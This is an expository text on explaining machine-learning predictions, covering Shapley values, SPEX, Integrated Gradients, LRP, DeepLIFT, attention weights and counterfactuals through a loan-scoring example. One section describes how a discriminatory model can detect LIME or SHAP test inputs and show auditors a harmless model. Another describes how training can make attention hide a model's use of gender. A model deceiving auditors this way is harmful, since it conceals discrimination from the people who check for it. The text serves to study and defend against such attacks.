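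Another way to remove a column is to retrain the model without it. Lundberg and Lee list this as one of the older Shapley methods, and for 20 columns it would require training more than a million models. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN could do this with much less computation. These pretrained networks take the labelled rows of a new table as part of their input and make predictions without further training, so leaving out a column only requires another run. The result resembles conditional absence. Without A, the network would learn to rely on D instead, and the two columns would again get 0.25 each. These values describe how useful each column is to a network that can adapt, not what one fixed credit model did with an application.

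### Removing words

Text has no obvious baseline value either. The simplest option is to delete a word, but this can change the meaning of a sentence or break its grammar. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example of praise. Deleting "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", which is grammatical but means the opposite. If "fails" is deleted instead, the result is the ungrammatical "Her acting never to impress", and a drop in the score might mean that "fails" was important or only that the network handles broken grammar badly. LIME's usual treatment of text also deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so it can't separate the effect of a "not" in the first sentence of a review from the effect of one in the last.

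Kang and colleagues replace words with a mask token, a placeholder that marks a gap, so the other words keep their positions. In their example, masking "never" changes the prediction from positive to negative. Some language models are pretrained on text with such gaps, although usually with only a small share of the words missing. A model trained only to predict the next word has not been trained on such gaps, and may process the placeholder as just another unfamiliar word.

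A third option is to fill the gap with likely words from a language model and average the results. The sentences then read naturally, but the new words depend on their neighbours. In "Her acting never ___ to impress", the most likely candidates are "fails" and close equivalents such as "ceases", so the meaning hardly changes and "fails" gets almost no credit. This is another case of conditional absence, because the surrounding words already convey much of what the missing word contributed.

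Deleting or masking a word tests whether the network uses it, but creates odd inputs. Resampling the word tests what it adds to its context. For a short sentence, it may be worth trying more than one of these methods and checking whether the same words stay important.

### Groups of words and long texts

Kang and colleagues report that methods which score one word at a time give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", without showing that the two words depend on each other. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain, such as the 4 points for debt and missed payments. Interactions are difficult to compute because there are so many possible ones. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five words, and earlier methods could handle only about 20 features.

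SPEX can handle about 1,000. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each possible group of features. For the loan model, let a be −1 if high debt is present and +1 if it is absent, and define b and c in the same way for missed payments and short employment. The score is then

score = −0.5 − a − b − 0.5c + ab

For the refused applicant this gives −0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3, as it should. Of the eight possible terms, those for ac, bc and abc are zero. Kang and colleagues rely on a similar property of language models, that a small number of groups accounts for most of the output. They choose which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover a message from a noisy transmission. An important group leaves a pattern in the outputs across many masked copies, and decoding the pattern identifies the group without a search through all the others.

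R² measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output on masked inputs. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For the loan model, dropping the ab term leaves the equal-weight linear fit, which has an R² of 0.69. On reviews and question-answering texts, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20% better than methods that score features separately.

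However, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features in an input of 100, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by using another regularity, that important large groups of features usually contain important smaller ones. The loan formula has this pattern, since it includes a and b as well as ab. In samples from two tasks, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked copies of the input, trains a set of decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX with about one-tenth as many runs.

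Even so, the largest setting in their tests takes nearly 37,000 model runs to explain one prediction about a 512-word review. About 200 terms were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned, but that is still far more than most people will read. The random masks also hide about half of the words on average, so a high R² shows that the explanation predicts the model's output on texts with many words missing. It may be weaker evidence of how small changes to a complete review affect the output.

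Long texts are slow to explain even without interactions. *Rule of Thumb* reports that SHAP took an average of 22 minutes per explanation for a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals. The test ran without a graphics processor, to imitate an ordinary computer.

### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

Removal methods require running the model on altered inputs, which outsiders often can't do. Instead, they sometimes train a stand-in on the model's published decisions and explain that. *Rule of Thumb* repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organization The Markup, using two stand-ins with the same 69% accuracy. SHAP assigned importance to different features in each, so an auditor could hardly tell which explanation was true of Amazon's ranking system.

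An owner who does grant access can prepare for the test. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build a discriminatory model that looks harmless when tested with either method. The deception relies on the unnatural inputs created by removing features. If column D always equals A in real applications, a row in which they differ must come from a test. A detector sends inputs it classifies as real to a biased model and all others to a harmless one.

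To train the detector, the researchers altered real rows as LIME or SHAP would and trained a set of 100 decision trees to tell the altered rows from the originals. They used three datasets, covering 6,172 defendants from Florida (COMPAS), crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the defendants and communities, the biased models used only race, and the harmless models used one or two columns of random values. For the loans, the biased model used only gender, and the harmless model used the size of the repayments relative to income.

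| | Defendants | Communities | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: harmless feature ranked first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP: race or gender no longer first, one harmless feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP: race no longer first, two harmless features | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Real cases decided as the biased model would, LIME attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real cases decided as the biased model would, SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

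After the attack, the program still decided every real case in the test by race. But for one defendant, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0, while the weight it gave to a column of random values went from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. In this experiment, LIME added random noise to every column, which makes altered rows easy to spot, while SHAP filled gaps with typical values from the data. The detector made more mistakes with SHAP, so the program treated some real people as tests and gave them the harmless model's decision. Attackers also need to know roughly which method the auditor will use, because programs built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Changing LIME's width or distance measure did not protect against the attack.

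*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this result almost exactly on the defendant data. *Rule of Thumb* ran ten experiments with the same kind of attack, and in nine of them LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5% of cases. The models in these studies were artificial and discriminated on a single feature, and none of the studies shows that a real company has hidden discrimination this way. But they show that a clean LIME or SHAP report is weak evidence of fairness when the model's owner has a reason to cheat.

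Most defences try to make the altered inputs more realistic, so that a detector has more trouble telling them from real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes several earlier defences. Neighborhood SHAP takes its replacement values from similar people, EMaP keeps altered rows close to the real data, and CLIME uses constraints that experts must write by hand.

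Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence compares the model's prediction for each altered row with its predictions for the most similar real people. If they disagree too often, the auditor suspects an attack and recalculates the explanation without the suspicious rows. This brought race back among the top features for the defendants. The defence also detected every attack without a false alarm, but only with a suitable threshold. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 on their scale worked. For LIME, it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor would have trouble choosing it in advance for an unfamiliar model.

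Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, reasoning that the two methods fail under different conditions. The combination resisted attacks designed for either method alone, but the researchers did not test it against an attack designed for the combination.

*Rule of Thumb* proposes avoiding altered inputs. Its method uses only decisions the model has already made about real people and finds which features predict them, so the model's behavior on artificial rows doesn't matter. In its developers' own tests, it ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of the ten. Because it measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses that feature, it can even assess features the model never receives. A lender whose model has no access to race could therefore find race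 listed as important if it predicts the model's decisions.

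## Gradients, relevance and attention weights

Removal methods can need thousands of model runs to explain one prediction. Someone with access to the network's internals can often get numbers with less computation by using the gradient. The software that trains networks calculates it for all features in one backward pass, working from the score back to the inputs. Attention weights take even less extra computation, because a language model already computes them for every prediction. But neither a gradient nor an attention weight is defined as a contribution to the score.

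### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, the effect on the score of a slight change in a feature. A contribution is the amount the feature added to the score compared with a baseline. Suppose a lender's model lowers the risk score by 0.1 for every $1,000 of income. The sensitivity is the same for every applicant, but the contribution depends on the applicant's income. With a baseline of no income, an income of $30,000 contributes −3.

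A saliency score is the absolute value of the gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, and *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as an attribution. Unlike a raw weight or gradient, the product doesn't depend on whether the lender records income in dollars or thousands of dollars.

For the refused applicant in the loan model, the gradients are 4 for high debt, 4 for the missed payment and 1 for short employment. All three inputs equal 1, so gradient times input gives the same numbers. They match the occlusion results and double-count in the same way. For the all-zero applicant, the gradients are 0, 0 and 1. Saliency therefore assigns no importance to debt or missed payments for this applicant, although having both would lead to a refusal.

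Gradients also fail when a function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This is called saturation. Probabilities saturate too, because they barely change near 0 or 1 even when the evidence gets much stronger, so the score is usually better to explain than the probability.

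Thresholds cause the opposite problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). Gradient times input assigns x a contribution of zero just below the threshold, but 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the unit's output is only 0.01.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a straight path from the baseline to the input. For a baseline b and an input x, the contribution of feature i is

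(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

where t is the fraction of the path covered. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a contribution of 1, as it should.

In the loan model, A = B = C = t along the path from the all-zero applicant to the refused one. The hidden unit computes max(0, 2t − 1), so it stays inactive until t reaches 0.5. The gradients for high debt and the missed payment are each 0 before that point and 4 after it, so each averages 2. The gradient for short employment is 1 throughout. The contributions are therefore 2, 2 and 1, which add up to the required 5.

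A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking the total against the correct value. With only five points, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the loan model's contributions are 2.4, 2.4 and 1. These sum to 5.8, so the lender would know to use more points.

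The method satisfies several formal requirements, or axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero contribution. Plain gradients break this rule in the saturated example.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions.
- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the change in the output, as in the local accuracy rule for Shapley values.
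- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If a lender averages the scores of two networks, the attributions for the combined score are the averages of the separate attributions.
- **Symmetry.** Two interchangeable features with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal contributions.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also lists the property that attributions stay the same when a feature's scale is shifted or stretched, provided the model is adjusted to match, so a lender could change currency units without changing the attributions.

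Many curved paths also satisfy every axiom except symmetry. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry too. But a method can also average over several paths, as Shapley values do by changing one feature at a time in every order. The axioms therefore narrow the choice but leave more than one method, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

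### Inputs with no halfway point

A path from a black image to a photograph passes through darker versions of the photograph, which are still pictures, but the path to the refused applicant passes through someone with half a missed payment. No such person exists, so the lender has no data to check whether the network's scores for such people make sense.

This can change the explanation. Consider another network for the same loans:

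score = 4·max(0, 2A + B − 2) + C − 2

It gives all eight possible applicants the same scores as the original. It behaves differently between those eight points because its hidden unit becomes active two-thirds of the way along the path and responds twice as strongly to A as to B.

| Method | Original network (A, B, C) | Other network (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 1 |
| Shapley values | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
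| Gradient | 4, 4, 1 | 8, 4, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 2, 1 | 2.67, 1.33, 1 |

The two networks differ on fractional inputs, so Integrated Gradients does not break implementation invariance here. But one lender would tell the applicant that debt mattered twice as much as the missed payment, and the other would say they mattered equally, even though both lenders would make the same decision about every real person. For yes/no columns, methods that evaluate the network only at values the column can take avoid this problem.

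Categories have no midpoint either. The point halfway between the earlier embeddings for salaried work and self-employment, (0.5, 0.5), does not represent a type of employment. For text, the analyst usually starts with every word's embedding set to zero, moves them all to their actual values at the same time, and adds up the contributions of each word's coordinates. The points between zero and the embedding for "bad" generally don't correspond to any word, so for most of the path the network's input contains no real words.

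Even the baseline, an all-zero embedding, is not a word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a length of zero represents complete unimportance. The argument is reasonable but depends on how training turned out. They advise checking that the baseline gets a near-zero score, but a network could give a meaningless input such a score for the wrong reasons.

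The method can still find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed. It highlighted "how many" in questions that asked for a number, as expected, but it also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target, the method assigned identical contributions to atoms with different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from properly combining information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

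Income and age have plenty of valid intermediate values but no neutral baseline. A baseline age of zero, for example, would compare an applicant with a newborn. With the income model above, an applicant earning $30,000 gets a contribution of −3 if the baseline is zero, so income appears to help. If the baseline is an average income of $50,000, the contribution is +2, so income appears to count against the same person. Both contributions are correct, but they compare the applicant with different baselines.

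Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that analysts choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. A lender could compare a refused applicant with people it had narrowly approved. That comparison would be relevant to the refusal, though the baseline still wouldn't be neutral.

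### Repairs for text and time series

For text, researchers have tried to keep the path closer to real language. Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, replaces the straight line with a path through points near the embeddings of actual words. Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. This keeps the other words from turning into non-words, but the word under study still passes through meaningless points. The method also needs a separate path for every word, so a long text takes more computation to explain.

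According to *TIMING* (2025), the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients on time series is zero at every time step. The path from that baseline to the input scales up the whole series at once, so a heartbeat keeps its shape while its height grows, and the network never receives one part of the series without the others. TIMING, a version of Integrated Gradients designed to take the order of time steps into account, keeps some stretches of the series at their real values while it scales the rest.

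Changing the path does not help if a zero baseline has the wrong meaning. In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out that analysts often normalize a time series before training, which shifts its average to zero. Suppose a meter records an appliance's power use as 0, 0, 4, 0. Subtracting the average of 1 gives −1, −1, 3, −1. Zero originally meant that the appliance was off, but now it means average consumption. A method with a zero baseline may therefore give credit to the idle periods.

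Their solution is to re-express the input and add a step that converts it back before it reaches the network. The network itself doesn't change, and any attribution method can explain the combined model in terms of the new inputs. They propose several kinds of input, including:

- **Min-zero values.** The lowest reading becomes zero, and the shift is stored as an extra number at the end. The example becomes 0, 0, 4, 0, −1.
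- **Differences.** Each reading is replaced by its change from the previous one, after keeping the first. The example becomes −1, 0, 4, −4, so flat stretches are zero whatever their level.
- **Frequencies.** The series is written as a sum of waves, which suits engine noise or sound better than individual moments do.

On household power data, using min-zero values stopped DeepLIFT, an attribution method that also uses a baseline, from giving credit to periods without a signal. However, Rezaei and Liu discard the contribution of the extra number because changing it would shift the whole series, so the remaining contributions no longer have to add up to the change in the output. An analyst must also know the data well enough to choose a suitable representation, since a flat line might mean inactivity in a movement sensor but something important in a heart trace.

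### Sharing out the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the inputs that produced it. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j in the next layer. An input that supplied half of a unit's sum gets half of its relevance. The rule conserves relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer if we count the constants as inputs.

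The refused applicant's score of 3 consists of 4 from the hidden unit, 1 from short employment and −2 from a constant. The hidden unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1, so its 4 is divided into 4 for high debt, 4 for the missed payment and −4 for the constant inside the unit. All the contributions add up to 3, but the features receive 4, 4 and 1, the same numbers as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules match gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability. Conservation alone therefore doesn't ensure a sensible division among features, because the constants can receive a large amount.

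DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, instead passes back differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the actual input, records how much each unit changed, and divides the change in the score into contributions that add up to it. Constants contribute nothing because they are the same in both runs.

In the loan model, the sum entering the hidden unit rises by 2, from −1 for the baseline to 1 for the applicant. The unit's activation rises by 1, from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in activation by the change in the sum and uses the result, 0.5, where an ordinary backward pass would use the gradient. High debt and the missed payment each changed the sum by 1, so each gets 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 2. Short employment gets 1. These attributions agree with those from Integrated Gradients, but computing them takes only one backward pass.

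The Rescale rule can miss effects that cancel. It does so with another of the earlier formulas, 4A − 4·max(0, A − B) + C − 2, which gives each of the eight applicants the same score as the other formulas do. Its hidden unit is inactive for both the all-zero applicant and the refused one, so there is no change to pass back through it. The rule gives all 4 points to high debt and none to the missed payment, even though the applicant would have been approved without the missed payment.

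Another rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative changes separately and averages their effects over both possible orders. High debt raises the hidden activation by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after the missed payment, an average of 0.5. The missed payment lowers it by 0.5 on average. Multiplying by −4 gives −2 for debt and +2 for the missed payment. Debt also contributes 4 points directly, so each feature receives 2 points in total.

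Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same problem in a network trained on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of its tasks was to detect sequences containing binding patterns for both the proteins GATA1 and TAL1, but gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally gave the TAL1 pattern no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the network's final layers corrected this. The experiment is useful because the researchers had inserted the patterns themselves and knew what the network needed to find.

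DeepLIFT and LRP both depend on how a network performs its calculation, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Sundararajan and colleagues give two formulas that agree for every pair of numbers x and y:

- max(0, max(0, x) − 1 − max(0, y))
- max(0, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, y))

For x = 3 and y = 1, with zeros as the baseline, the Rescale rule gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the upper formula and 2 and −1 for the lower one. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

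### Relevance in language models

Researchers developed LRP for images in 2015. Modern language models are transformers, networks built from alternating attention and feed-forward blocks, and LRP's original rules don't fit their calculations. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to measure the importance of attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights, but did not follow relevance all the way back to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), other early adaptations skipped the feed-forward blocks.

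Attention causes difficulty because it multiplies a weight by the information the weight applies to, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the information is 4, the product is 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, a total of 4, so relevance is no longer conserved. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance equally, giving 1 to each. It also has special rules for the step that produces the attention weights and for normalization, which keeps activations within a steady range.

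The AttnLRP paper reported more faithful explanations than competing methods on models such as Llama 2 and Flan-T5. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related version that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so one backward pass is enough. By comparison, occlusion would need about 1,000 model runs for a text of 1,000 tokens, and Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The 2026 paper applies the method to transformers that forecast time series, and averages the size of the relevance scores over many examples to estimate how much each input variable matters overall.

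Equal division is simple but somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a network multiplies three quantities, each equal to 2, to get 8. If it multiplies the first two together before the third, the third gets a relevance of 4 and the others get 2 each. If it starts with the last two, the first gets 4 instead, even though the product is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a related concern, that relevance may not match the change in the output when a token is removed.

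*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance methods for transformers have neglected position. A transformer needs each word's position as well as its identity, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. An explanation that ignores the relevance of position leaves out part of what the model used.

Adapting the rules to each new kind of network also takes work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies rules to the basic operations that the software already records to calculate gradients. It goes backwards through this record and normally waits until an operation has received all its relevance before dividing that relevance among the inputs. Working with basic operations makes the method easier to apply to new designs, but it doesn't settle how to divide relevance among the factors of a product.

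### What an attention weight measures

Attention combines information from several tokens into a weighted average. The network first represents each token by a hidden state, a list of numbers that may also reflect the words around it. It then gives each token a relevance score sₜ and converts the scores to weights:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results. A hidden state with a large weight counts for a lot in this average, so it is natural to highlight the corresponding word and call it a reason for the prediction.

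But attention weights apply to hidden states, and a hidden state can contain information from several words. In "not bad", the state at "bad" may include the effect of "not", so a high weight on "bad" doesn't show which word mattered. Several states may also carry the same information. If two of them would each give a score of 2 on their own, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Information can also bypass attention through other parts of the network.

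*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether these problems occur in practice. It mainly used bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. A bidirectional LSTM is a network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying news, identifying patients with diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions.

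"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. It ranked words by attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. On most tasks the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed much better with each other. In simpler networks that processed each word separately before averaging, agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, which suggests that the low agreement was largely due to the mixing of words in the hidden states.

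Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". Shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006, and a search found weights that emphasized "was" but gave practically the same prediction. They ran such searches on many texts, allowing the classifiers' output to change by at most 0.01, and often found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. In the diabetes task, however, shuffling the weights changed positive predictions considerably, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the disease.

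In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published the same year, Serrano and Smith removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and checked whether the predictions changed. Larger weights were sometimes more important, but gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects of removal better than the size of the weights did. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

### The reply, and a way to hide a word

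Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on LSTMs. They compared learned attention with equal weights for every word, to see whether a task needed attention. They trained eight more networks from different random starting points, to see how much attention normally varies. They trained an adversarial network to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. They also gave attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, to see whether the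 weights identified useful words.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
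| LSTM, adversarial weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, equal attention weights scored almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these tasks because attention can hardly explain a decision that doesn't need it. They also found that attention weights normally vary somewhat between repeated training runs, particularly for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's altered weights are less surprising for those patients.

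The adversarial networks show that one consistent network can attend to very different words and still predict well. On diabetes, the version in the table lost accuracy, but a milder one matched the original's 0.775 while attending quite differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. But they give more importance to the simple network's results, where the original weights helped on all four tasks and the adversarial weights usually hurt.

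This is good evidence that attention had learned which words tend to be useful, but weaker evidence about an individual prediction. A word can be informative for the task in general without having influenced the LSTM's decision about one patient, and the simple network may use the word differently than the LSTM does.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues showed how a developer could hide a model's reliance on chosen words, such as words that reveal gender. They added a penalty during training for attention to these words. The networks learned to give the words little attention while still relying on them, usually with little loss of accuracy. The altered attention maps misled study participants into thinking that a gender-biased model did not use gender. Low attention to gendered words is therefore poor evidence that a hiring model ignored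 a candidate's gender.

The exchange established that attention weights can contain useful information, but that a weight alone doesn't show how much a word contributed. Most of these experiments used LSTMs with one attention layer. Reading attention weights as reasons is no safer in a large transformer, which has many layers and heads and, after the first layer, mixes hidden states that already contain information from other words. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agreed with feature importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention did not work as an explanation.

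### Attention as a guide for another model

Attention can also help train other models. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate German, French and Arabic into English. They computed attribution maps from an existing teacher model and added them to the attention layers of a smaller student. Maps based on the teacher's attention were among the three kinds that improved translations most. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input produced smaller and less consistent gains.

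Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the finished translation, so the maps gave the student information about the answer that it would not normally have. The student's improvements can therefore be used to compare the maps but don't show how well it would translate without them. The researchers also trained another transformer to reproduce each kind of map. The maps it reproduced most accurately, including those from attention, generally helped the student most. Attention maps may have done well partly because they suited the student's attention layers, which would not make them a more faithful account of why the teacher chose a word.

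## What would have changed the decision, and what was enough for it

An attribution divides a score among the features, but an applicant usually cares more about the decision. Features can explain a decision exactly in two ways. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose actual values would have produced the same decision whatever values the other features had.

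For the refused applicant, clearing either the debt or the missed payment would bring approval, but a longer time in work would not. Neither high debt nor a missed payment is sufficient alone, but together they are a sufficient reason for the refusal, because they keep the score at 2 or more however long the applicant has been in work.

A comparison with the earlier additive model, 2A + 2B + C − 2, shows that attributions don't contain this information. A score of 0 counts as approval here.

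| | Loan model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (A, B, C) | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Smallest changes that bring approval | Clear A, or clear B | Clear any two of the three |
| Smallest sufficient reasons for refusal | A and B | Any two of the three |

A counterfactual change reverses a decision, so it must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Any sufficient reason left intact would keep the decision the same.

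### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received one with £45,000. Their definition assumes that all the other variables stay the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, and they search for it by solving

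min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual input, x′ the altered input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The left-hand term penalizes missing the desired output, and d penalizes large changes. In practice they find the best x′ for one value of λ, then raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. The search can use the same software as training, but it adjusts the input and leaves the weights alone.

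For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k varies in the data. If five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $90,000, the median income is $40,000 and the median distance from it is $10,000. A raise of $10,000 then counts as a distance of 1. Adding up absolute differences also favours changes to only a few features, which are easier to communicate.

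Wachter and colleagues used a small network to show how much the distance matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The table gives the changes that would have raised one Black student's predicted grade from −0.77 to the average, 0.

| | Earlier grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
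| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each column's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Unscaled distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score, so the search produces an implausible grade average. The search also gave race values such as 0.9 and −0.3 until the researchers restricted race to 0 and 1. After that, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race, while those for white students never did. These counterfactuals are useless as advice, but they are good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

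### Offering more than one change

In the loan model, clearing the debt and clearing the missed payment are equally near, so the distance can't choose between them. The lender could offer both. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once by minimizing

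(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The loss is zero once a counterfactual is safely on the desired side of the boundary, so making larger changes does not reduce it further. The matrix K has entries Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant is larger when the counterfactuals differ more from each other. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is zero if they are identical.

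For yes/no features, DiCE's distance is the share of features that differ. "Clear the debt" and "clear the missed payment" lead to profiles that differ in two of the three features, so K₁₂ is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.64. If the lender offered "clear the debt" and "clear the debt and work longer", the diversity would be only 0.44, and the average change would be larger too. DiCE would therefore choose the first pair, which is more useful.

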